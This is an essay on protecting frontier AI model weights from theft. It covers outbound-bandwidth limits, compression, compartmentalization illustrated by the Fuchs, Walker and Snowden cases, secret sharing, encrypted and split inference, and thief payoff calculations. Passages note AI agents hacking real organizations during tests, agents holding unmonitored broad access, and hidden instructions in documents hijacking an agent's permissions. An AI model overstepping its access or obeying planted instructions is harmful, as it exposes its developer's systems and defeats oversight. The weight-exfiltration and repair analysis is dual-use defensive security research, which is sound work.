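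The same applies within a company, because a thief needs to reach only the least secure server that holds a copy of the weights. A developer therefore has to protect its older data centers as well as its newest, just as West Germany's steering locks went into old cars too.

Coverage matters less when the thief wants one particular model. A state looking for weaknesses in a certain company's model cannot use a competitor's instead, so that company's security matters most.

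### How long it takes to send the file

Immobilizers reduced theft even though the police didn't catch a larger share of thieves. A thief in a parking lot has little time, so a small delay can be enough. Hackers inside a company's network may have months, so slowing them down helps only if somebody notices them before they finish.

Because the weights are so large, their owner can slow a thief down by limiting how fast data leaves the network. Suppose a thief has reached the 3.6-terabyte file from the first section and has to send it out. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, this takes 48 minutes. If the company limits outgoing traffic so that the thief can send only 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 360 days.

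Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of finishing undetected as (1 − d)^T, where d is the owner's chance of detecting the theft each day and T is the number of days the transfer takes. They assume a d of 0.1% because they expect attackers to adjust their activity to stay inconspicuous. The last column of the table shows the results if the owner is 20 times better at detection.

| Outlet | File | Time | Success at 0.1% daily detection | Success at 2% daily detection |
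|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 3.6 terabytes | 48 minutes | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 3.6 terabytes | 360 days | 70% | Under 0.1% |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 0.9 terabytes (4-bit version) | 90 days | 91% | 16% |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 225 gigabytes (16 times smaller) | About 23 days | 98% | About 63% |

The owner needs both limited outbound bandwidth and good detection. If detection is poor, even a theft that takes a year will probably succeed, and if the connection is fast, the thief finishes before anyone looks. A smaller file weakens this combined protection because it takes less time to copy out, which leaves less time to detect the theft.

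The formula treats every day as equally risky, although a thief who sends more data per day is probably easier to spot. It also assumes that the owner stops the transfer as soon as it is detected, which won't happen if nobody reads the alert for a month.

### How small the file can get

Developers commonly shrink models to half or a quarter of their original size to run them more cheaply. A thief can shrink them further, because the stolen copy does not have to work right away. Brown and colleagues shrank two small open-weight models much further than developers usually do, then retrained them to recover some of the lost performance.

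The smaller model has 1.5 billion parameters. Compressing it from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which the paper describes as 16-fold compression, lowered its score on MMLU only from 56.5% to 54.9%. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The retraining used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the ability must have come from the compressed file. But the MMLU score understates the damage, because the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by about half.

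The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, lost much more. At 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, a loss of about half its lead over guessing. At 3 bits, it still scored 65.5%. It received only a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller model, so it is unclear whether larger models are harder to restore or this one needed more retraining.

The paper also extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold. The researchers measured how closely the shrunken numbers matched the originals, but did not test whether a model that small still worked. They tested nothing near the size of a frontier model. A multiple-choice exam is also a poor guide to long coding or hacking tasks, in which small errors can add up. A cautious owner can therefore reasonably assume a 16-fold reduction, but nobody has shown that a frontier model would keep its most valuable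 abilities after shrinking that much.

Model owners can do little to stop thieves from shrinking the file. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

### Narrowing the outlet

Owners have more control over how much data can leave their systems each day. Brown and colleagues call upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defenses, and Anthropic caps outgoing data this way. In our example, the owner could hold a thief's chance of getting the 225-gigabyte file out undetected to one in ten by raising the daily chance of detection from 2% to about 10%. It could also leave detection at 2% and cut the upload limit from 10 gigabytes a day to 2.

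A company's product affects how tightly it can limit outgoing data. A model that answers in text sends each user very little data. By the paper's estimates, adding one image a day multiplies the average user's traffic by about 50, half an hour of speech by about 1,000, and half an hour of video by nearly 40,000. This extra traffic makes it easier for a thief to hide stolen weights. One solution is to produce the images, sound and video on separate servers, so that the machines holding the most valuable weights send out only text. Developers also have to move the weights between their own sites over fast connections, which need separate protection.

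The payoff formula shows whom such limits would deter. Take the thief who values a full copy at $500 million, and suppose the 0.2 chance of getting it is now only the chance of reaching the file. With the 225-gigabyte file, a narrow outlet and 2% daily detection, p falls to about 0.13 and the expected gain falls from $55 million to $22 million, even if the shrunken copy works as well as the full one. A thief who values the copy at $5 billion would still expect to gain more than $500 million. If the file could not be shrunk, both would expect to lose money. A narrow outlet could therefore deter even a state, but only if the file stays large and the owner is good at detecting intruders. The state could not succeed through patience alone, because every extra day is another chance to be caught.

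Limits on outbound data don't stop an employee from copying the file onto a drive, and at 225 gigabytes it would fit on an ordinary memory stick. Like the immobilizer, these limits block one way of stealing and make the others more attractive, including bribing an employee with access to the servers.

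## Dividing access among people: compartmentalization and its record

An employee who can carry a drive out of the building can get around a limit on outgoing data, so the owner also has to limit what each employee can reach. Armies and intelligence services have worked on this problem much longer than AI companies. Their usual answer is compartmentalization, and we know a lot about how it fails because many failures ended in a trial or an official inquiry.

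### The rules and what they stop

The basic rule is need-to-know, meaning that people get access to information only if their current task requires it, however senior or trusted they are. At an AI developer, this means a salesperson's account can't open the weights. Need-to-know reduces the number of people worth bribing or hacking, but it does not restrain those who need access.

Compartmentalization gives each project its own list of members. Joining one project gives no access to the others, so a thief who gets into one compartment has to start over to reach the next. But some people have to combine the projects' results and run the computers they share, and they can usually see into several compartments.

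Under two-person control, nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. To launch a nuclear missile, for example, two officers have to turn keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule stops a lone insider or a hacker with one stolen account. It fails if the two people conspire, or if the second one approves every request without reading it.

Separation of duties gives different steps of a process to different people. In an accounts department, the employee who approves an invoice should not also send the payment. Similarly, an engineer who changes the code that controls access to the weights should need a colleague's review before the change takes effect. This review stops people from quietly giving themselves new access, but not from misusing the access they already have.

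Logs record who opened what and when. An administrator can often alter the logs on the machines they run, so someone else has to keep a copy that the administrator can't change. Logs make it easier to identify a thief, but they don't block the theft. They therefore deter an employee who expects to stay in the country much more than one who already plans to leave.

### Three spies whose jobs crossed compartments

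General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Most of the project's more than 100,000 workers did not know they were helping to make a bomb. The main exception was the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bomb. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let the scientists there discuss each other's work.

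Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the project with a British team. He worked in New York on a method of enriching uranium, then moved in 1944 to the theoretical division at Los Alamos. The theorists calculated how the parts of the bomb would behave together, so Fuchs understood the whole design, and in 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos who also spied for the Soviet Union, could supply only rough sketches. Compartmentalization limited what Greenglass could give away, but it could not limit Fuchs in the same way because his job required him to know how the parts fit together.

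John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in late 1967. The Navy used these keys to set up the machines that encrypted its messages, so someone with the keys and a similar machine could read the messages. They concerned many separate operations but passed through the same communications rooms, and handling the keys was part of Walker's work. He lost his access when he left the Navy in 1976, but by then he had recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman. He later recruited his brother and his son. The FBI arrested him in 1985 after his former wife reported him.

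The Navy then tightened its two-person rule, under which two authorized people must be present whenever anyone handles the most sensitive keys. This would have made it harder for Walker to copy keys while alone on duty, but he had already shown that he could recruit colleagues. Recruiting was risky, however. His daughter, who served in the Army, turned him down, and in 1984 Whitworth wrote anonymously to the FBI offering to expose the ring.

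Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), copied a large number of classified documents and gave many of them to journalists in 2013. He was already in Hong Kong when the first articles appeared. He had worked as a systems administrator, a job that requires wide access because administrators move files and repair accounts for everyone else. The House Intelligence Committee later said he took 1.5 million documents, though the number is disputed. Reuters reported in October 2013 that the NSA had not yet installed its latest monitoring software at his site in Hawaii.

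The NSA announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to replace about 90% of them with automation. But in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not meaningfully reduced the number of people with privileged access and did not always lock its server racks.

All three men had jobs that required access across compartments. Fuchs had to understand how the parts of the bomb worked together, Walker handled other people's messages, and Snowden looked after other people's computers. An organization can reduce the number of such jobs but can't eliminate them, so it should apply its strictest controls to the people who hold them.

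### When divided information hides a threat

The 9/11 Commission described the opposite failure. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one future hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put them on a watchlist until late August 2001. An FBI agent investigating an earlier al-Qaeda attack then asked to join the search for Mihdhar. An FBI analyst refused, believing that the rules separating intelligence from criminal cases forbade it. The Commission concluded that the analyst had misunderstood the rules. It thought investigators with more resources and a different approach might have found the two men, although they would also have needed luck.

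The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report recommended replacing a need-to-know culture with a need-to-share one, and agencies put more material on shared networks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from one of these networks and gave them to WikiLeaks. Most of them probably had nothing to do with Manning's work.

An AI developer can make the 2001 mistake on a smaller scale. One team may notice a strange login and another a burst of traffic, but only someone who knows about both would suspect a theft. Security staff therefore need to see across compartments, which makes them attractive for spies to recruit. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent who spied for Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001, searched the bureau's case files for his own name to check whether anyone suspected him.

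Secrecy also slows research, though good measurements are rare. The economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the US government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War, in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it. The study measured secrecy between companies, not between teams in the same company.

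In a well-known story about secrecy within Los Alamos, the physicist Richard Feynman supervised young technicians who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months. Some of the gain probably came from better scheduling of the machines, and one group's experience can't give a reliable estimate of how much secrecy slows work. Still, people who know the purpose of their work can notice mistakes and suggest shortcuts.

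### Who can open the weights file

No leading developer seems to publish how many employees can reach its weights. The number could be small, because RAND found that most uses of a model don't require read access to the whole file. Employees can instead work through an interface that lets them query the model or run approved experiments without copying the weights.

Such an interface can protect the weights even when people gain unauthorized access to the models. In the April 2026 incident involving Anthropic's contractors, they had unauthorized access to the company's models for several weeks, according to The Next Web, but never reached the weights.

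Practice has sometimes been looser. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force that aims to make RAND's highest security level, SL5, possible for American AI labs. She said in a May 2025 talk that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, though she expected this to become less common (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). A copy on a laptop bypasses most of the rules described above, because its user can open it without asking anyone.

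Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a stricter procedure, in which an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This makes it less likely that a hacker who takes over one account will reach the weights, and it gives the security team fewer open accounts to watch.

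However, Anthropic designed the 2025 standard to stop "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access or can request it for a limited time. The standard therefore isn't meant to withstand dishonesty by the people who can use the approval procedure. The procedure may still stop some of them, especially if the approver asks questions. In the same document, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps, so some people or systems could evidently get around parts of its controls.

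Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind the standard, and the new version took effect in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, security must now protect against insider threats, and Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. But Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report still placed sophisticated insiders out of scope, so the company's own protection probably falls short of what it recommends for the industry.

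Anthropic also shares some security information widely inside the company. It redacts the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections, but gives the full version to all full-time employees. This helps employees hold the company to its goals, but it also means any of them could leak the document.

### OpenAI's tents and the hires from intelligence

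OpenAI's best-known internal rule, "information tenting", mainly protects ideas. The Financial Times reported on it in July 2025, and McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes it as a set of limits on who can see sensitive algorithms and discuss them in shared spaces. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only employees cleared for that project could discuss it in communal areas. The company also kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connected to the internet, and blocked connections to outside networks unless someone had explicitly approved them.

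The tents made work harder. McKay reports that a source complained to the newspaper that employees got access to either all of a project or none of it. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* also describes frustrated teams and slower collaboration. An all-or-nothing rule can weaken compartmentalization, because someone who needs one detail has to get access to everything. According to McKay, OpenAI later refined its approach.

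Thiergart warned that AI companies would lose too much productivity if they adopted the extreme compartmentalization of secret US government programs. This is a serious objection to restricting who can see ideas, because researchers constantly build on each other's work. It applies less to restricting the weights, since a researcher who gets results through an interface rarely needs the file itself.

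By late 2026, the companies had started hiring people who used to catch or run spies. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes another Financial Times report. OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years had led its corporate security since August 2025. It had also added turnstiles and "tented spaces" to its offices. Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. Meta put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

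These hires could help decide whom to trust with access, which access rules alone don't settle. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to try. It also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure employees after they join. A two-person rule works only if an adversary doesn't control both people, so vetting matters even where the rule is strict.

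### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). They reached salary records, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

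Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said that Cathedral never reached source code, customers' conversations or model weights. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. It said Cathedral had overstated the national security implications and had not disclosed all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, as good security research requires.

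The intrusion is mildly encouraging about compartmentalization, because breaking into the personnel software didn't give Cathedral the weights. Anthropic also says that Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the outside products (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). But Anthropic stands to benefit from this account, and if Cathedral held back, as it claims, the intrusion doesn't show how far a real thief could have gone.

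The data Cathedral reached would still have been useful to someone trying to steal weights. Internal messages can reveal who works with the weights and who approves access to them, and salary records can help a recruiter decide how much to offer. A developer that guards its weights well but leaves its personnel system exposed still helps a thief identify people to approach.

### Jobs that span compartments at an AI developer

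Cluster administrators have the role closest to Snowden's. They keep thousands of AI chips running, and someone with full control of a machine can usually read whatever is in its memory, including the weights. If they also run the approval system, they may be able to switch it off, so another team should run it and keep the logs.

Some work requires the raw weights. Researchers who study how a model works internally have to examine individual numbers, and engineers who compress a model have to rewrite the whole file. A developer can reduce the risk by having them work inside a closed computing environment that lets out only small results, or by giving them a smaller, less valuable model when that is enough for the experiment. But an engineer preparing the newest model for release can't work on a substitute, just as Fuchs couldn't have done his calculations with only part of the bomb's design.

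Cloud companies host many of the servers, and their staff may have physical access to the machines without being authorized to read the weights. Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have security equivalent to its own, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval before anyone deploys a model. But a developer can't watch another company's technicians as closely as its own. Hardware that encrypts data so that even the machine's operator can't read it could reduce how much the developer has to trust them.

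AI agents may soon have the widest access of all. An agent that writes code, runs experiments and searches internal documents is more useful when it can reach more systems, so developers are tempted to give it broad permissions. Thiergart argued that companies should treat their models as a new kind of insider threat. Anthropic's disclosures already give some reason for concern. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, the events in the company's August 2026 report include a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Chowdhary notes that in July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had hacked real organizations during the company's tests.

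Outsiders don't know how much such an agent could access. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that Anthropic had not answered his question about which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. The answer also matters for theft by humans, because a thief may be able to use an agent's permissions by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads, without bribing anyone.

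Agents also complicate two-person control. Two copies of the same model are less independent than two people, because an instruction that deceives one copy will probably deceive the other. In 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. That seems reasonable for minor edits, but a human should give the second approval for anything that gives access to the weights.

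### Fewer useful insiders, and more of them needed

Compartmentalization lowers the thief's expected gain in two ways. First, most insiders can take less, because an employee with no access to the weights has nothing to copy, and one who works on an older model can't take the unreleased one. Second, two-person control means the thief has to recruit more people.

Suppose a recruiter approaches employees one at a time. Each has a 10% chance of agreeing, a 30% chance of reporting the approach and a 60% chance of quietly refusing. After a quiet refusal, the recruiter can move on to the next employee, so the recruiter succeeds if somebody agrees before anybody reports. The chance of that is 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%. If the theft takes two people, the recruiter has to succeed twice, and the chance falls to 25% × 25%, or about 6%.

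The table puts these invented chances into the earlier payoff formula, on the assumption that the theft always works once the thief has recruited enough people. As before, the thief can use 0.9 of the copy's value, spends $20 million on the attempt and expects to lose another $15 million from the risk of being identified.

| Insiders needed | Chance of recruiting them | Gain if a copy is worth $500m | Gain if a copy is worth $5bn |
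|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $78m | $1,090m |
| 2 | 6% | −$7m | $246m |
| 3 | 1.6% | −$28m | $35m |
| 4 | 0.4% | −$33m | −$17m |

Requiring a second person makes the theft unprofitable for a thief who values a copy at $500 million, perhaps a criminal group or a commercial rival. A state that values a copy at $5 billion would still expect to gain unless the theft required at least four people. The table probably understates the effect, because each recruit also wants to be paid and could inform on the others, as Whitworth nearly did.

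But the calculation assumes that recruits are strangers to each other, whereas Walker recruited a friend and two relatives. A recruit may know which colleagues are in debt or angry with the company. States can also threaten an employee's family abroad or get their own people hired, and neither requires finding an employee who will take a bribe. Hackers don't have to persuade anyone if they can take over both accounts.

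A developer should measure compartmentalization by the smallest number of people or accounts that could get the weights out together. If ordinary researchers need two approvals but one administrator can turn off the approval system, that number is one. The developer should include its administrators, hosting partners and AI agents in this assessment.

Anyone with full access can still take the entire model, because the weights are a single file rather than documents spread across many compartments. To reduce what that person can take, the owner would have to divide the weights, not just access to them.

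## Splitting the weights so that no part works alone

A frontier model is already split across many chips while it runs, because no single chip can hold it. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes two common ways to do this. Both divide up the model's layers, which are the successive steps of its calculation. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next chip. In fully sharded training, each chip holds a slice of every layer and collects the missing slices from other chips when it needs them.

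This does little to protect the weights. The chips sit in one cluster with the same administrators, so someone who can read one chip's memory can probably read the rest. Each piece is also just ordinary numbers, so a thief who gets 90% of the pieces has 90% of the model. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that such a thief could keep the stolen weights fixed and train only the missing ones.

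### Cutting a secret and sharing it

Secret sharing divides a secret into shares so that anyone with fewer than the required number learns nothing about the secret. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. Simply cutting a secret into pieces gives less protection. If the owner of a safe with an eight-digit code gives four digits to each of two people, each person has only 10,000 codes to try instead of 100 million.

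To share the number 7, the owner picks a second number at random, say 5, and uses the line 7 + 5x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means dividing by 11 and keeping only the remainder.

| Holder | x | 7 + 5x | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Third | 3 | 22 | 0 |

Any two holders can recover the 7, because two points determine a line. The first two holders see that their shares rise by 5 in one step. Going back one step from the first share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The other two pairs get the same answer.

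A single holder learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows that the line has the value 1 at x = 1, but every possible secret has a line that fits. If the secret were 0, the random number would have to be 1, and if the secret were 2, it would have to be 10. Since the owner picked that number at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. To require three holders instead of two, the owner replaces the line with a curve.

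An owner could split every weight this way, but each share would be as large as the original file. It is easier to encrypt the file and split only the key, which is usually 256 bits long. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that would suit this. It encrypts each table of weights with its own key and encrypts those keys with a master key, so someone who copies the file without the master key can't run the model. But the design relies on a trusted server to hand out keys, and a thief could attack that server instead. If the owner splits the master key among three sites and requires two of them to take part, a thief can't get the key by breaking into one site, and the owner can lose one site without losing the model.

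The owner can change the shares periodically without changing the secret. Adding the line 0 + 3x turns the shares 1, 6 and 0 into 4, 1 and 9. Any two of the new shares still give 7, but the first holder's old share and the second holder's new one give 1 instead. A thief therefore has to break into two sites between changes, rather than collecting shares over several years.

Splitting the key takes few resources and protects stored weights strongly, but it stops protecting them once the model runs. The chips have to multiply by the actual weights, so the server obtains the key, decrypts the file and loads the unencrypted weights into memory. CryptoTensors does this too. A thief with access to that server can take all the weights, however carefully the owner has split the key to the backups.

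### Calculating on shares

The holders can do some calculations without bringing their shares together. If each of the three holders multiplies their original share by 3, the shares become 3, 7 and 0. Any two of the new shares give 10, which is 3 × 7 modulo 11, and nobody has had to reconstruct the 7.

Secure multiparty computation builds whole programs from steps like this. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a version where several servers hold shares of both the model and the user's input. Adding shares or multiplying them by a public number takes little computation. But the servers have to exchange messages whenever they multiply or compare two secret numbers, and running a language model involves doing both constantly.

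A thief who breaks into one server learns nothing about the weights, but running a model with split weights is extremely slow. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure hosted models, PUMA was the first system to do this for a model with 7 billion parameters. It used three servers and took about five minutes per token, so an answer of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, would take about 33 hours.

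Progress since then has been gradual. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a two-server method that ran 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier one in tests on BERT and GPT-style models. Its standard setup hides the user's input and treats the weights as public, though it can also work with weights split between the servers. With more servers, a thief would have to break into more places, but the calculation would also be slower. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time for small neural networks from under a second to several seconds, even without network delay.

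PUMA and FuseFSS also assume that a compromised server still follows the protocol and only tries to learn from the data it sees. Hackers who control a server don't have to follow the protocol. Ma and colleagues mention SHARK, a system designed for servers that deviate from it.

### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, which only someone with the key can read. It is slow, partly because the program has to refresh an encrypted number after a limited number of multiplications. *Cerium* (2025) needed 5,890 refreshes to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. One Nvidia B200 chip took 241 seconds to produce the first token of the answer, about 12,000 times longer than the 0.02 seconds it needed without encryption. Eight B200s took 43 seconds with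 encryption. In November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues) reported 21.6 seconds for the same model and a prompt of about the same length, on eight chips of a different type.

Even if these systems were fast, they would not stop theft of the weights. TurboFHE encrypts the prompt but leaves the weights unencrypted on the server. Most research in this field is about protecting users' data from the company that runs the model, not protecting the model from thieves. An owner could encrypt the weights too, but every multiplication would then take more computation. The key that decrypts the answers could usually decrypt the weights as well, so the owner would also have to protect that key.

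Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is 350 times the size of Llama-3-8B. No developer could serve a model of that size to the public with either method today.

### Keeping the most important part back

Microsoft researchers proposed a much faster compromise in *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024). They use a standard technique to rewrite a table of weights as a sum of simpler tables, ordered from most to least important. They keep the first few in a protected place, such as the owner's cloud server, and put the rest on an exposed machine, such as a customer's laptop. Each machine multiplies the input by its own part, and the protected machine adds the results.

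The protected machine disguises what it sends, because the exposed machine's user could eventually work out the missing part from the real inputs and outputs. Suppose the exposed machine holds the weight 4, and the protected machine needs 4 × 3 without revealing the 3. The protected machine adds a random number, 5, to the 3 and sends 8. The exposed machine returns 4 × 8 = 32. The protected machine has already calculated 4 × 5 = 20, so it subtracts 20 and gets 12.

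SLIP assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the method works and has full control of the exposed machine for as long as they like, but can never get into the protected machine.

The exposed part is useless on its own. In some types of layer, removing fewer than ten of the simpler tables from a single block raised the model's perplexity from about 10 to several thousand. The largest model tested, LLaMA2-7B, has 7 billion parameters.

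A thief would try to repair the exposed part, and there is less evidence on whether that would work. The researchers tried to restore Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, with further training. Repair got easier as they exposed more of the model, but it failed for splits that gave the exposed machine 92% to 97.5% of the computation. They used only Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 short examples, and a method that leaves most of the weights unchanged. A thief with more data and computing power might do better. Brown and colleagues, for example, used a billion tokens of training data to restore a heavily compressed model.

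*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) later proved that the messages between the two machines reveal nothing useful, and added checks that catch an exposed machine returning false results. The proofs assume that the split is "safe", meaning that the exposed part helps a thief no more than ordinary questions to the model would. The claim that large models can be split safely is a hypothesis, and the Phi-2 test is the main evidence for it.

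The delay looks tolerable, but the figures come from a simulation. For a simplified version of Llama 2 with a third of its layers split, the exposed machine took 150 milliseconds, sending data back and forth took 71, and the protected machine took less than one. *SecureInfer* (2025) measured a similar arrangement, which divides the work between a graphics chip and a trusted execution environment (a hardware-protected area of a processor). This arrangement took about twice as long as the graphics chip alone.

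The simulated figures don't include the preparation. To calculate the 20 in the example, the protected machine needs the exposed weight and has to do the multiplication itself, with a new random number each time. It therefore still does much of the work it was supposed to hand over, but does it in advance. It also has to store both parts of every split layer, so a thief who breaks into it needs little else.

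SLIP makes the most sense for an owner who wants to run a model on customers' devices. A frontier developer could use it to reduce the number of places that hold the whole model, for example by putting the exposed part in many data centers and the rest at one very secure site. But the sites would have to exchange data at every split layer for every token, which would be slow over long distances.

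### Parts that stop fitting together

Unextractable Protocol Models are meant for groups of strangers who pool their computers to train and run a model that none of them could afford alone. Each participant holds one stage, which is a few consecutive layers of the model. The scheme relies on most participants being honest and on an attacker controlling only a small share of the computers. Even with a small share, an attacker could collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names.

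To prevent this, neighboring participants keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose a model has two stages, one that multiplies by 6 and one that multiplies by 10, so together they multiply by 60. The participants double the first number and halve the second, which gives 12 and 5. Later they multiply the first by 5 and divide the second by 5, which gives 60 and 1. The model still multiplies by 60 after each change. But a thief who took the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second change has 12 and 1, which together multiply by 12 instead of 60.

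In the real scheme, the participants multiply their weights by a large table of random numbers, then delete the table. The numbers are chosen so that the neighbor can reverse their effect exactly. For Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the table has more than 4 million entries, so a thief can't guess it. After 10,000 changes to the weights, the model predicted text practically as well as before. With a change every 30 seconds, the model took about 3% longer to run and used about 10% more memory.

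Combining stages from different times produced a model no better than one with random weights. Long and colleagues then trained this mismatched model until it worked again. That took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a new model to the same level, and about 80% for a stricter target.

These results are promising, but they come from simulations on a single machine, and the largest model, GPT-2 XL, had only about 1.5 billion parameters. The repair test also made every layer a separate stage. With several layers per stage, a thief would have fewer mismatches to repair, which might take less work. The paper also describes a shortcut that would make repair take almost no work under certain conditions. The scheme relies on monitoring and a waiting period for new participants to prevent those conditions. The researchers work for Pluralis Research, which wants to reward people for training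 models together, so they have an interest in the scheme working.

Brown and colleagues were less optimistic about a related defense that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2023. The defense regularly changes the weights inside a model's attention layers, which relate the words in a text to each other, without changing the model's answers. They found that an attacker could undo the change for one layer with only a few dozen training steps, but that recovering the whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the defense was not enough by itself. Adding noise to the weights made them harder to recover, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 6%, and the researchers thought a skilled attacker could filter it out.

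The two papers' findings are compatible. The defense that Brown and colleagues tested changes weights within a layer, so a thief who has one complete layer has everything needed to undo it. Long and colleagues also change the connections between stages, which nobody can restore from one stage alone. Both papers found that repairing a whole model took a lot of resources with the methods they tried, but a better method might take fewer. An owner should therefore treat the 60% as what the best known repair requires, not as a guaranteed minimum.

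Some thieves would still find repair worthwhile at that price. For a model that cost $200 million to train, roughly the reported figure for Gemini Ultra, 60% is $120 million. Adding this to the earlier payoff formula lowers the expected gain of a thief who values a copy at $500 million from $55 million to $31 million. For a state that values it at $5 billion, the gain falls only from $865 million to $841 million. The need for repair would stop most criminals, because they don't have a training cluster, and would leave little profit for a rival who wants the weights mainly to save on training.

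Inside a single company, changing the weights helps only if the thief collects the parts at different times. This could defeat someone who reads a little of the model from memory each day and sends it straight out. But a thief with access to the whole cluster can copy every part at the same moment, hide the copy on a disk inside the network, and send it out slowly, because the copied parts will still fit together a year later.

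### When the holders work together

In Shamir's example, two dishonest holders can recover the secret without the third finding out. Multiparty computation has the same weakness. If the servers' operators pool their shares, or one thief gets into enough of the servers, the weights are no longer secret. SLIP fails if someone at the protected site helps the thief.

Unextractable Protocol Models tolerate some collusion, but the risk rises steeply with the attackers' share of the computers. An attacker needs every stage within three consecutive periods, because participants know the most recent changes and can use them to match up neighboring periods. For a hypothetical network with ten stages, three copies of each stage and a change every 30 seconds for about a year, the paper's formula gives attackers with 1% of the computers about a 1 in 43,000 chance of getting the whole model. With 5%, they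 would almost certainly succeed. The formula assumes that the network assigns computers to stages at random each time. The proposed safeguards, such as keeping each computer at the same stage, should lower the risk.

Frontier model companies would probably not give the parts to strangers. They could use their own sites or a few partners, which makes a conspiracy less likely. But one company's sites tend to share administrators, a login system and software, and a thief who gets control of one of these may be able to take the parts without a conspiracy.

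### How many break-ins a thief needs

Suppose a thief has a 20% chance of breaking into any one site. If the owner splits the weights among three sites so that the thief needs all three shares, and the break-ins are independent of one another, the thief's chance of getting everything is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose one administrator can open all three sites, and the thief has a 10% chance of bribing or hacking that person. If the total risk at each site is still 20%, the chance of breaking into it some other way is about 11%. The thief's chance of getting everything is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.11 × 0.11, or about 10%. Almost all of that risk comes from the administrator, so adding a fourth or fifth site would barely reduce it.

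A software flaw has the same effect if all the sites run the same program. The table uses an assumed 5% chance that the thief has a flaw that opens every site, and again keeps the total risk at each site at 20%. The last two columns use the earlier payoff formula and costs.

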